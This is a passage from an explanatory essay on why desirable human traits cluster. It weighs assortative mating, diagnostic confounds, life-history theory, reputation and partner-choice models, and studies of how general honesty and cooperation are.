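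Twin studies already benefit from this. In the example above, one twin's height would correlate with the other twin's schooling at about .06 in both identical and fraternal pairs, so the twin method would attribute the whole correlation to the family environment. For single traits too, matching between mates makes twin studies underestimate heritability and overestimate the influence of the shared environment, according to *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics*. Mate choice therefore doesn't explain the twin evidence for a heritable p factor.

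Genome-wide studies can use the same logic by including the parents' variants in the analysis, which isolates the effect of the variants each child happened to inherit. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, compared ordinary and family-based genetic correlations for 435 pairs of traits and found significant differences for 22. For example, the genetic correlation between schooling and body mass index shrank from −.29 to −.07. Partner correlations accounted for 41% of the variance in the ordinary estimates but only 15% in the family-based ones, as expected if matching between partners inflates the ordinary estimates.

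For many other pairs, the two estimates were similar. But family-based estimates are imprecise, and the study could easily have missed moderate differences. For depression, common variants explained 8.2% of the variance in the ordinary analysis and 2.5% in the family-based one, which leaves very little signal for estimating its genetic correlation with any other trait. Tan and colleagues think matching is the main reason for the drop, though parents' genes may also have affected children through the home they provided.

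*The structure of psychiatric comorbidity without selection and assortative mating* reports the most direct test of the p factor, using DNA from both parents and a child in 25,293 Norwegian families. The researchers calculated polygenic scores, which add up the variants associated with a condition, for ten disorders and neuroticism. They then removed the part of each child's scores that the parents' scores predicted. The same factors appeared before and after this step: a p factor dominated by depression, neuroticism and anxiety, and narrower factors for neurodevelopmental disorders, psychosis and constraint (anorexia and obsessive–compulsive disorder as opposed to alcohol problems). Partners' scores were uncorrelated for the p factor but correlated at .08 for psychosis and .26 for constraint.

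This is weaker support for the p factor than it seems, because the weights in the scores came from ordinary genome-wide studies. If matching has given a variant for alcoholism a false weight in the schizophrenia score, children who inherit it will score higher for both disorders, within families as well as between them. The researchers acknowledge that such bias may remain. Partners may also match on general mental health even though their p scores don't correlate. A score that explains 1% of the differences in a trait correlates with it at .1. If partners correlated at .14 on the trait, their scores would correlate at .1 × .14 × .1, or .0014, which is too small for a study of this size to detect.

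One way forward is to estimate matching, direct genetic effects and parental influence together. *The Multivariate SEM-PGS Model* (Lyu, Balbona and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does this for two traits at a time. In simulations, the method gave reasonably precise results with more than 16,000 families. Leaving out the effects across traits there biased even the estimates for each individual trait.

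### Personality traits are less affected

Couples hardly match on the Big Five. Schwaba and colleagues used polygenic scores from partners, siblings and cousins in Britain and Iceland to estimate how genetically similar partners have been over recent generations. The inferred genetic correlations between partners were .01 to .04 for the five traits, compared with .37 for educational attainment in an earlier Norwegian study. *Personality Genomics*, a review, also reports little matching on personality. Openness is a partial exception, probably because it correlates with education, politics and religiosity, on which couples match strongly.

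These figures compare partners on the same trait, whereas the inflation comes from matching across traits. One partner's neuroticism could correlate with the other's low conscientiousness even if partners didn't resemble each other on either trait. But if partners' scores also correlated at .04 across traits, one generation of matching would add only about .02 to the correlation between the two traits' scores.

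Differences in polygenic scores between fraternal twins predicted differences in their personalities as strongly as the scores predicted personality in the general population. By comparison, predictions within families are only about 60% as strong as those in the general population for educational attainment, and about 75% as strong for externalizing problems (such as aggression, rule-breaking and drug use). Schwaba and colleagues also ran a family-based genome-wide study with up to 50,725 people. Its results had an average genetic correlation of .86 with the ordinary genome-wide results, and the correlation was significantly below 1 only for neuroticism (.75) and agreeableness (.79). So mate choice probably contributes little to the modest genetic correlations among the Big Five, though it may contribute more to those involving antisocial behaviour.

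### Errors in diagnosis

Misdiagnosis can inflate genetic correlations even if everyone mates at random. Suppose one in ten participants diagnosed with depression in a study actually has bipolar disorder. Variants that raise the risk of bipolar disorder will then show about a tenth of their usual effect in the depression results, even if they don't affect the risk of depression.

Matching between partners adds to the inflation caused by diagnostic errors. When Border and colleagues simulated three generations of matching with diagnostic errors of 5%, the two together could produce 97% of the genetic correlation between attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and depression. For bipolar disorder and depression, the simulation produced only 37% of the correlation, even with errors of 15% and five generations of matching.

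Loose definitions are a related problem. Some very large studies count people as depressed if they report having sought help for low mood or tick a few boxes on a form. *Understanding the genetics of peripartum depression* notes that such groups include people with clinical depression, but also people with mild symptoms, another disorder or high neuroticism, and some who take antidepressants for other reasons. Common variants explain 11–13% of the variance in depression defined this way, compared with 26% under clinicians' criteria. Some of the loose definitions also have higher genetic correlations with other disorders, so they seem to measure general distress more than depression. *Assessment and ascertainment in psychiatric molecular genetics* points out that recruitment can bias the results in either direction. For example, a depression study that excludes patients with any second diagnosis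 may hide real overlap.

*The predicament of heritable confounders* (Cai, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general criticism that questionnaires and health records pick up heritable differences unrelated to the disorder in question. A plausible example is readiness to see a doctor. If it accounted for a fifth of the genetic variance in each of two otherwise unrelated diagnoses, their genetic correlation would be √.2 × √.2, or .2. Larger samples don't help, because they also make estimates of the confounder's effects more precise, and a second study that diagnoses people the same way will repeat the error. Cai and colleagues conclude that genetic correlations from such data cannot show how disorders are genetically related.

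Family comparisons don't solve this problem. If one sister inherits a greater readiness to seek help than the other, she will receive more diagnoses, which will look like genetic overlap between disorders in a within-family study. Twin studies that use the same records or questionnaires have the same weakness. Measuring a trait in several ways helps more. In the Big Five study, Schwaba and colleagues compared Estonians' descriptions of themselves with descriptions by people close to them, and the genetic correlation between the two averaged .84. What personality genetics measures is therefore mostly visible to other people, although the correlation was only .68 for conscientiousness.

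### Genetic correlations with a social origin

Of the psychiatric correlations, the one between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is the least likely to be explained by mate choice. Most of the correlation between anxiety and depression also remains after correcting for mate choice, but it is more likely to be confounded by how people report distress. The correlations between alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia, and between attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and depression, could be largely or wholly artefacts. A p factor based on genome-wide data has the same uncertainties because its loadings are calculated from these correlations.

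When mate choice causes a correlation between two traits, calling it "genetic" is accurate but easy to misunderstand. Children of an anxious mother and a hard-drinking father may well inherit a raised risk of both problems, and knowing about one risk would help a doctor predict the other. The risks occur together because of how the parents met and what each found acceptable in a partner. In a society with different courtship habits, the same variants could have the same effects and the correlation could be absent. Editing a variant that directly affects only drinking would not change a child's anxiety unless drinking itself affected it.

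## Fast and slow life strategies as an explanation of trait clusters

Shared genes and mate choice can make traits correlate, but neither explains why impulsiveness should go with aggression and early sex rather than with, say, shyness. Some psychologists try to explain this with life-history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide limited energy among growth, survival and reproduction. They think people differ in how early and how heavily they invest in reproduction, and that much of personality follows from this. The biological theory is well established, but there is little evidence that it explains why good traits go together in people.

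### Why some species live fast

An animal that spends energy on offspring has less left for growth or fighting disease. Sear (2020), in *Do human ‘life history strategies’ exist?*, contrasts the mouse, which grows quickly, breeds early and often, and dies young, with the elephant, which does the opposite. Biologists call this range the fast–slow continuum. Del Giudice (2020), in *Rethinking the Fast-Slow Continuum of Individual Differences*, estimates that it accounts for 70–80% of the variation in such traits among mammal species, or 30–50% after allowing for body size.

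Danger can favour early breeding. Suppose animals that wait an extra ten years to breed grow larger and then have twice as many young. If 1% of adults die each year, about 90% survive the wait, and waiting produces 1.8 times as many young on average as breeding early. If 10% die each year, only 35% survive, and waiting produces 0.7 times as many.

That calculation leaves out population growth. In a growing population, early breeders gain an extra advantage because their young also start breeding sooner. If an animal breeds once, at age *T*, and has *B* daughters if it lives that long, its line grows at the rate

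*r* = (ln *B*) ÷ *T* − *m*

where *m* is the yearly death rate. A higher *m* lowers *r* by the same amount for every breeding age, so it gives early breeders no advantage over late ones. Deaths that strike all ages alike affect the evolution of breeding age only if crowding reduces fertility or the survival of the young, as Del Giudice points out. The popular claim that a dangerous world favours a fast life therefore depends on how the population is regulated.

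### From species to personalities

Belsky, Steinberg and Draper applied evolutionary reasoning to child development in 1991. In Sear's account, they proposed that children from stressful families, including those whose fathers are absent, reach puberty and begin having sex early. The girls also become anxious and the boys aggressive. According to the theory, such people would have more descendants than people who waited if fathers invest little and relationships are unreliable. Later versions treated family stress as a cue to the local risk of death. Ellis and colleagues (2009) distinguished harshness, meaning high death rates, from unpredictability, and expected them to have different effects. According to Del Giudice, models usually predict earlier breeding when adult survival is unpredictable, but later breeding when the survival of the young is unpredictable.

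Figueredo and colleagues instead looked for one largely inherited dimension in questionnaire answers. They called it the K-factor, after the ecologists' symbol for the population size that an environment can sustain. Sear traces this approach to the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who ranked human races from fast to slow. She finds little theoretical or empirical justification for his theory. The later work keeps the assumption that everyone has a place on a single, mostly genetic scale, though it doesn't focus on race.

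The theory predicts that impulsivity, risk-taking, aggression, early sex, short relationships and a readiness to exploit others will occur together as parts of a fast strategy. It groups planning, caution, cooperation, stable relationships and heavy investment in children as parts of a slow one. Del Giudice also counts conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility as slow traits. *Is it good to be bad?* reports that some researchers regard psychopathy as a fast strategy that puts finding partners ahead of raising children.

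The argument for including risk-taking is fairly direct. People who can expect a long life have more to lose from a fight, so caution suits those who postpone having children. Sear notes that the biological model behind this argument covers only risk-taking, not cooperativeness. The argument for including cooperation is looser and concerns parenting. People who invest heavily in children need lasting partners, and a friendly disposition helps them keep one. People might inherit the whole fast or slow set of traits, or everyone might be able to develop either set, depending on cues in childhood.

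### Do the answers form one dimension?

The Mini-K, a widely used questionnaire, has 20 items about planning, community involvement, and relationships with parents, partners, family and friends. *Live fast, die young and sleep later* cites a survey of 2,095 adults in which a single factor, the K-factor, accounted for 70% of the reliable variance in 20 scales covering thought and behaviour. The K-factor, a health factor and a general factor of personality together formed a broader factor, Super-K, which explained 91% of the variance among the three.

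The 91% is weak evidence for a single dimension, because three factors give only three correlations, which are too few to test whether one factor fits. Del Giudice also leaves the general factor of personality out of his list of fast and slow traits, partly because people's tendency to describe themselves favourably contaminates it.

Other analyses find at least two dimensions. *On the Psychometric Study of Human Life History Strategies* reports evidence of two independent dimensions. A follow-up, *The structure and invariance of human life history indicators* (2020), found a small negative correlation between Super-K and competition for mates. If the two were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation should be strongly negative.

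A more basic problem is that the full-length questionnaire has no questions about puberty, births or any other life-history trait. Sear found only a few studies that compared scores with such events, and they did not find the predicted associations. In three studies, people with "slow" scores had more children, not fewer. She suspects this is because the questionnaires score religiosity as slow, and religious people tend to have larger families. Gruijters and Fleuren (2017), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, add that the method confuses what behaviour achieves with the mechanism that produces it. Saving money, staying married and helping neighbours may all serve a slow strategy without sharing a cause inside the person.

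The scoring can also be circular. Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, give the example of neuroticism. Worry and caution seem to fit a slow strategy, but neuroticism correlated with supposedly fast traits. Researchers then classified it as fast and took the correlation as support for the theory.

Studies of actual life events give mixed results. Sear describes a French survey in which reproductive and health traits fell into fast and slow groups. In British data the clusters differed between White women and women of Pakistani origin, and studies in the United States and Serbia found little clustering. A British study using Mendelian randomization linked a woman's age at her first period to her ages at the births of her first and last child, but not to risk-taking. The lack of a link to risk-taking is a problem for the theory, because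 risk-taking is the behaviour most expected to belong in the cluster.

### Why people are not like species

Zietsch and Sidari think the whole approach rests on a mistaken analogy between differences among species and differences among people. Humans are taller than rabbits because the two species have long been under different selection, whereas one brother is taller than another because he happened to inherit more variants for height. Selection can match large bodies with careful parenting in one species, and small bodies with little parenting in another, because the two don't interbreed. Within a species, sexual reproduction keeps breaking up such combinations. With random mating, an association between variants on different chromosomes halves in each generation, so only about 3% of it is left after five. When Zietsch and Sidari simulated strong selection for particular combinations of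 traits, the resulting correlations were weak and vanished once selection stopped. The correlations were weaker when more variants affected the traits, and thousands affect human psychological traits.

Zietsch and Sidari offer another explanation for why desirable traits go together. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and many damage several traits at once, just as a random change to an engine is more likely to worsen both its power and its fuel economy than to improve one at the other's expense. People with fewer harmful mutations would then do better on many traits. Mate choice could strengthen this pattern if healthy, capable people pair up with one another. This explanation fits the positive genetic correlations among most mental disorders, including autism and schizophrenia, which some life-history theorists place at opposite ends of the fast-slow continuum. It explains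 less about moral character. Zietsch and Sidari's genetic correlations concern physical and mental health, and Del Giudice objects that they include none of the core behavioural traits, such as impulsivity and risk-taking.

Differences in resources can also hide trade-offs. Sear calls this the "big car–big house" problem. Someone on a fixed income must choose between a big car and a big house, but rich people often have both, so the two go together across a population. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in South America, women who had their first child early were no less likely to survive afterwards, and they went on to have children at a higher rate.

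The psychological theory has also developed largely apart from the biology it is named after. In *The evolution of life-history theory* (2019), Nettle and Frankenhuis point out that the fast–slow idea came from patterns in data on species, not from formal models. Their follow-up, *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, reports that the fast–slow continuum appeared in all 20 of the recent psychology papers they sampled, but in only 2 of 20 papers on other species. So the success of life-history theory in biology is mostly not evidence for the version that psychologists use. In *On the use of 'life history theory' in evolutionary psychology* (2020), Stearns and Rodrigues think that the continuum leaves much of the variation unexplained even in comparisons between species.

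### Harsh childhoods and early puberty

Childhood cues could still produce trait clusters even if people don't inherit a fast or slow set of traits. *A Double-Track Pathway to Fast Strategy in Humans and Its Personality Correlates* lists several findings that seem to support this. They link family disruption and father absence to earlier first periods, and earlier first periods to earlier sex, sexual risk-taking and earlier pregnancy.

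Genes could account for much of this. A woman who inherits a tendency toward early puberty may have children young, with a partner who doesn't stay. Her daughter may then grow up without a father and reach puberty early because she inherited the same tendency, even if his absence had no effect. Zietsch and Sidari report that few studies control for shared genes, and that the associations often weaken or disappear when they do. Figueredo and colleagues' own twin study estimated the heritability of the K-factor at 65% and the contribution of the family environment at zero, even though siblings usually share experiences such as poverty and father absence.

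Del Giudice calls the twin findings a major challenge, but he doesn't think they settle the matter. If some children are genetically more sensitive to family stress, identical twins will respond to it more similarly than fraternal twins, and a standard twin analysis will count the difference as genetic. He also cites studies in which children matured faster after traumatic events such as earthquakes. Earthquakes strike families regardless of their genes, so these studies are better evidence of an environmental effect than father absence is, though they don't show that ordinary family stress has the same effect.

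Stearns and Rodrigues consider better nutrition a plausible alternative explanation for early maturation in many situations. Well-fed children reach puberty sooner, so a hard childhood could delay puberty if it means less food. Sear cites a Brazilian study in which early adversity was associated with later first periods. She also cites a review which found that the link between father absence and early puberty is common in Western samples but does not hold across cultures.

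*Harshness Predicts Reproduction in Brazilian Municipalities and US Counties* (2026) reports an association across places rather than people. But places differ in schooling, religion and access to contraception as well as in danger, and a correlation across counties may not hold among the people who live in them. Even if harshness does affect childbearing, that wouldn't show that it also affects impulsivity or aggression.

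### Del Giudice's defence

Del Giudice accepts many of these criticisms. He calls the step from species to individuals an "ecological gambit", meaning a working assumption that may prove useful but that researchers must test in each case. He defends it by arguing that individuals face the same basic trade-offs as species. For example, a woman who delays having children can often invest more in each of them, as can a species that breeds late.

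Del Giudice also thinks that hormones could coordinate the traits in a strategy. Testosterone, for example, regulates the balance among mating, parenting and survival in vertebrates. Zietsch and Sidari had argued that there is no master gene to coordinate so many traits. Del Giudice replies that none is needed, because thousands of variants with small effects can act through one hormonal system. This answers the claim that coordination is genetically impossible well, but it doesn't show that hormones coordinate honesty or planning with the timing of births. In a separate reply, Woodley of Menie, Luoto and colleagues reanalyze data on animal species and human twins to dispute four of Zietsch and Sidari's main claims.

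Del Giudice expects weak correlations because luck has a large influence on births and deaths. Suppose chance accounts for half of the variance in lifespan. A trait that explains a quarter of the rest, measured with a reliability of .8, will correlate with lifespan at only √(.5 × .25 × .8), or about .32. Actual correlations between personality and lifespan are mostly below .10. Luck can explain why personality predicts births and deaths poorly, but not why questionnaire measures of slow traits are almost unrelated to measures of competition for mates.

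To explain that, Del Giudice further proposes that there are several kinds of fast and slow people, which a search for one factor would miss. One slow type is caring and cooperative. Another is skilled, provides for a family, and is moderately agreeable at most. This proposal fits the data better than a single scale does, but it makes the theory harder to refute and weakens its most interesting prediction, that planning and kindness go together.

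### A narrower claim

Sear's review supports a more modest pattern. In studies of women, mostly from rich English-speaking countries, early adversity goes with earlier puberty, earlier first births and more risk-taking. The evidence for men is weaker, and some kinds of adversity go with later puberty in boys. In Brazil, early births, risk-taking and some signs of poor health tended to occur together, but early puberty was not associated with them. The pattern does not include honesty or kindness, and genes may explain part of it.

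Life strategies can tie traits together only if people have limited time and energy, and differ more in how they divide them than in how much they have. Something, such as a hormone, must also shift many behaviours together when that division changes. A language model has no lifespan or offspring, so this cause doesn't carry over. This gives the sceptics little support, though, because there is little evidence that life strategies tie good traits together in people either.

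## Reputation, partner choice and the separate parts of moral psychology

Honesty and kindness might go together because other people reward the combination. Friends, spouses and business partners tend to leave people who seem unreliable, and some evolutionary theorists think this pressure favours a consistently good character. Others describe moral psychology as a set of separate mechanisms for separate problems, such as catching cheats and caring for children, in which case someone who is good in one respect needn't be good in another. The two accounts can be reconciled, because separate mechanisms can still vary together from person to person.

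### Why a good character can pay

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that a conscience can be profitable. Suppose two people could start a business in which each would have chances to steal unnoticed. A purely calculating person would take those chances, so nobody who understood him would join him. Someone who would feel too guilty to steal misses out on that money but can find a partner.

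This works only if others can recognise her. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* outlines one explanation of how they might, the Frank–Hirshleifer model. Emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous even when generosity doesn't benefit them, and they also produce expressions that are hard to fake. The model's obvious weakness is that a cheat who learned to fake them would do very well. The paper found that people could not pick out defectors from a brief chat, which suggests that first impressions are a poor guide and that observers need to know something about past conduct.

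Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, derive fairness from competition for partners. If two equally skilled fishermen earn 12 together, and either could easily find another partner willing to split equally, neither has to accept less than 6 or has any reason to offer more. A man would lose his partner by insisting on 8, and by settling for 4 he would give up money he could earn with someone else. People who want a fair split avoid both mistakes without having to calculate.

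In the commentary *Competitive morality*, Roberts (2013) replies that mutual advantage explains only part of morality, because people also compete to look more generous than their rivals. The psychologist Pat Barclay developed a similar idea the same year, treating partner choice as a market. In his account, a person's value as a partner depends on how able, willing and available they are to help. Only willingness has much to do with moral character. A rich but grudging friend may be worth more than a kind one with nothing to give, so partner choice rewards things besides goodness.

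Generosity can reliably show willingness if a cheat would lose more by being generous than they would get back. *Cooperating to show that you care* states the general condition that honest signallers must gain more from a signal than they give up to send it, while dishonest ones must not. Suppose a partnership is worth 1 a month. Someone who means to stay for ten months gains by giving a present that costs 5, but someone who plans to take the money and leave after two months would lose by it.

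### What cheating in one domain costs

None of this yet explains why people should be good in several domains at once. Consider a man who can gain 1 by cheating at cards. His business partner has no interest in cards, but if she hears of it, she may conclude that he is a cheat in general and end a partnership worth 3 to him. Let *p* be the probability that this happens. Cheating gains him 1 and costs him 3*p* on average, so honesty at cards pays if

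3*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/3

The probability *p* is the chance that she finds out multiplied by the chance that she then generalises. If she finds out 60% of the time and generalises half the time, *p* is .30 and he has a net gain of .10 from cheating. If she generalises two thirds of the time, *p* is .40 and he has a net loss of .20. If nobody generalised, he would lose only card partners, and he could decide separately in each part of his life whether honesty was worthwhile.

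The partner's decision to drop a card cheat also needs explaining. Suppose she gains 3 from working with someone who is honest in business and loses 6 from working with someone who isn't, so she benefits on average only if the chance of honesty is above two in three. Suppose also that 80% of people are honest in business. If conduct at cards is unrelated to conduct in business, the card cheat also has an 80% chance of being honest in business, and by dropping him she gives up an average gain of 1.2. But if only half of card cheats are honest in business, she is right to drop him. Observers therefore have a reason to generalise only if conduct in the two domains is already correlated. Reputation can strengthen that correlation, but it doesn't explain well how it began.

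Reputation also can't create a correlation if everybody faces the same incentives, because two traits can covary only if people differ on both. In the example, everyone should be honest at cards when *p* is .40 and cheat when it is .30.

Differences in patience would solve both problems. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models how people judge one another. In the model, patient people are more likely to contribute to a group project and also more likely to return a favour later, so people choosing a partner can judge trustworthiness from the earlier contribution. Because the sacrifice is what matters, the results hold even for displays of loyalty that produce nothing useful.

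The card example shows how this could link conduct across domains. The gain from cheating comes before the loss. Suppose a patient man counts a future loss at 90% of its size and an impatient man at 50%. The patient man is honest whenever *p* is above .37, since 3 × .9 × .37 is about 1, and the impatient man only when it is above .67. Now suppose *p* is .3 at cards, .5 at work and .6 among friends. Both men cheat at cards, but only the patient man is honest at work and with his friends. In a population of such men, honesty at work would go with honesty among friends, but conduct at cards would predict neither because everyone cheats there. So even when people differ in only one underlying way, their conduct is correlated only across domains where some find honesty worthwhile and others don't.

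### Why trustworthy and untrustworthy people can coexist

Differences in honesty can persist even when honesty is advantageous, so observers still have something to learn about each individual. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) shows why with a simulated population. One player decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get a modest payoff, .56 in one example. If she does, the second player can cooperate, which gives each of them .77, or defect, which gives him 1 and her nothing. If the players know nothing about each other, the second should always defect, so the first should never trust him.

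In the model, however, some first players give up a little of their payoff to look at two of the second player's past decisions. Suppose these checkers trust only players who cooperated both times, and the other first players trust everyone. The table shows the average payoffs for three kinds of second player when 52% of first players are checkers and 48% trust everyone.

| How often he cooperates | Payoff from trusting people | Payoff from checkers | Average |
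|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | .56 | .77 |
| Half the time | .89 | .64 | .76 |
| 90% of the time | .79 | .75 | .77 |

Someone who nearly always cheats gains by exploiting people who trust without checking, and someone who is mostly reliable does nearly as well with people who check as with people who don't. Someone in between does worst, because he fails most checks but exploits trusting people only half the time. Selection therefore splits the population into reliable and unreliable types. That split makes checking worthwhile, since there would be little point in spending effort to check people who all behaved alike. Depending on the payoffs and mutation rates, the mix of types either stabilizes or cycles.

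The model explains lasting differences in one trait, but not why traits covary. Each simulated individual inherits one tendency for when it is the truster and another for when it is the trusted, and payoffs in one role don't depend on behaviour in the other. At evolutionary stability the two tendencies are statistically independent, so trustworthy individuals are no more trusting than anyone else. Being observed by others can thus make a person's behaviour predictable in one kind of situation without linking it to their behaviour in any other.

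People can also benefit from being predictable without being good. Wolf, Van Doorn and Weissing (2011), in *On the coevolution of social responsiveness and behavioural consistency*, argue that consistency can be an advantage because others can anticipate it. Someone who always fights over his property may have to fight less often than someone who does so half the time, because neighbours learn to leave him alone. A consistent bully can benefit from his reputation in the same way.

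### Do observers generalise?

Some experimental evidence suggests that people infer trustworthiness from some pleasant traits but not others. Stavrova, Evans and van Beest (2022), in *The Effects of Partner Extraversion and Agreeableness on Trust*, told participants in a trust game about their partner's personality. Participants were more willing to trust agreeable partners than disagreeable ones, but they trusted extraverts no more than introverts. A study of work groups also found more trust in agreeable members. People seemed to know about this preference, since they tried to appear more agreeable, but not more extraverted, when trust was at stake. However, the game experiments used descriptions such as "agreeable", which already generalise about a person's conduct. Someone observing real conduct would have to do much of that generalising herself.

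People who want to look reliable should also avoid seeming to calculate. A friend who agrees to help only after working out how much trouble it will be shows that he might refuse if it were more trouble. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this in two experiments with economic games. The first recorded whether participants chose to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them before they decided, and the second measured how long they spent considering the costs. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

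The evidence has since become weaker. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central finding from each of 26 papers, including this one, mostly with much larger samples. About half of the findings held up. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists the attempt on this paper as a failure, in the entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. The replication tested only one result, so some of the paper's other claims may still be right, but the experiments can't support strong conclusions.

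Jordan told the Yale Daily News that some reputation theories assume people cooperate to show that they are "nice guys" who will also cooperate in other situations, an idea she described as intuitive but without much empirical support. Whether such people exist depends on how much people who are good in one setting tend to be good in others.

### Separate mechanisms for separate problems

A different tradition gives reasons to expect little generality. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that the mind has a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Their main evidence came from a card puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Most turn over the D but forget the 7, which would break the rule if it had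 a D on the back. But when the rule concerns a benefit that people must earn or qualify for, such as "if someone drinks beer, he must be over 18", most correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

Critics reply that this rule also differs from the first in setting out what people may do instead of describing what is the case, and in making the relevant violation easy to imagine. Stronger evidence comes from a patient with brain damage who reasoned normally about safety precautions but did poorly on problems about social exchange. If damage can impair one ability and spare the other, the two can't depend entirely on the same mechanisms. But a single patient is weak evidence, and skill at spotting cheats is different from reluctance to cheat.

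Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, divides morality more broadly, originally into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. Each supposedly evolved in response to a different problem. Care, for example, supposedly evolved to protect vulnerable children, and purity to avoid infection. In American surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. A person can evidently score high on some foundations and low on others.

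The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry counts seven parts of morality, each corresponding to a type of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. He and his colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies and found that people almost always regarded these behaviours as good where the records mentioned their moral value. This is evidence that the seven are widespread moral values, but it is little evidence about whether the same people tend to have all seven, because a society can value both courage and fairness even if its bravest members are often unfair.

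These theories are about how the mind is organised, and a mind with separate parts can still produce correlated traits, just as exercise improves both the heart and the lungs. To find out whether honest people are also kind, researchers have to measure honesty and kindness in the same people.

### How general are honesty and cooperation?

In a classic study from the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in situations where the children believed nobody would know. For instance, a child might mark his own test with the answer key at hand or report his own athletic results. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The correlations between different tests were mostly low, averaging roughly .2, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends largely on the situation.

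A correlation of .2 means that of 100 children who were more honest than average on one test, about 56 would be more honest than average on another. That is hardly better than guessing. But a single test is a noisy measure of a lasting tendency, just as one day's meals are a poor measure of someone's diet. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, then the totals on two separate sets of *k* tests correlate at

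*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With ten tests in each set and *r* at .2, this comes to 2 ÷ 2.8, or .71. Of 100 children above average on the first ten tests taken together, about 75 would be above average on the second ten. The same data thus support the conclusion that one dishonest act is a weak predictor of the next, but also that children differ in a general tendency to be honest. In a 1963 reanalysis, the psychologist Roger Burton also found that the children's honesty was somewhat consistent across tests.

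Questionnaires also reflect this tendency. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of cheating and related people's dishonesty to their personality scores. People who score high on Honesty-Humility cheat less in such studies, which shows that the trait is more than a flattering self-description. This is limited evidence that good traits cluster, because the Honesty-Humility scale itself mixes sincerity with fairness and lack of greed. Psychologists who call all of these "honest" have partly assumed the cluster they want to find.

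The best-known evidence for cooperation is a 2014 study of more than 1,400 people by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand. The participants played several economic games in which they could pay to benefit someone else. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in the others and to be more helpful outside the games. Decisions made about four months apart correlated as strongly as decisions in different games. The researchers called this general tendency the "cooperative phenotype".

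Cooperators were no more likely than others to pay to punish people who broke the rules of fairness, and no less competitive. Many people would call cooperation, punishing unfairness and competitiveness virtues, at least in moderation, but only willingness to help others at a cost was general. Other experiments have found that people who punish selfishness toward a third person are more trustworthy than those who don't, although the difference shrinks when people can also help directly. So punishment may go with trustworthiness in some settings and be unrelated to cooperation in others, perhaps because people punish out of spite or a wish for status as well as out of fairness.

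The basic finding has held up elsewhere. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) reports positive correlations between choices in different games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Cooperative players were also more trusting of strangers in general, and they more often made deontological judgments in moral dilemmas, putting rules or duties ahead of the best overall result. The cluster therefore extends to attitudes outside the laboratory, though many of the games are similar and measure much the same willingness to give up money.

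Trust and trustworthiness are less closely related than one might expect. In an experiment described in *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, trustworthy players gave away an average of $1.89 in a second game where they could divide money as they liked, compared with $0.83 for less trustworthy players. Trustworthy people may also be somewhat more trusting, according to the review, but trusting people are not generally more trustworthy. One reason is that trusting a stranger is also a gamble, and a selfish person who likes risk may be happy to take it. McNamara and colleagues' model treats the two traits as entirely independent, which is too extreme for people, but a person can have one without the other.

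Twin studies disagree about whether moral foundations are heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's scores changed considerably over time, and they found little evidence of heritability. Zakharin and Bates later fitted more elaborate models to two sets of twin data and found heritable influences on two broad groups of concerns, one about individuals and the other about the group, and on some of the foundations separately. Their model also had to include a general moral factor, which was partly heritable.

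The questionnaire asks how much various considerations matter, and some people may rate everything as important. If that habit is heritable, it will appear in twin studies as part of the general factor. A general factor in these answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that some people are morally better across the board. People who say they care about fairness may also not behave fairly. The games are better evidence of fair behaviour because players give up real money.

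### Separate mechanisms with correlated settings

The weak generality in these studies fits a mind with several moral mechanisms whose settings depend partly on the same influences. The mechanisms need to share only a little. Suppose each honesty test uses a different mechanism, and one common influence accounts for a fifth of the variance in every test. Any two tests will then correlate at √.2 × √.2, or .2, as in Hartshorne and May's data. The other four fifths of the variance comes from the particular situation, the particular mechanism or chance. A researcher looking at single tests will therefore mostly see separate mechanisms, even though the total score on twenty tests would mostly reflect a general trait.

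Patience could be one such influence, since it affects every decision in which cheating brings a gain now and a loss later. The weight a person gives to other people's welfare could be another. It would link helping a stranger with keeping a promise, but not necessarily with punishing a cheat, since punishment may satisfy a grudge as well as help others. This would fit the limits that Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found. There is little direct evidence about which influences are at work, and the correlations alone can't identify them.

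*Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube, 2025) models how organisms respond to changing surroundings, and it also shows that the shared influence can be small. In the model, slight differences in condition are enough to make some individuals more responsive than others in several contexts, and these differences in responsiveness persist over time. The mechanisms for each context could be entirely separate, as long as the same condition affects what an individual gains or loses by responding in all of them.

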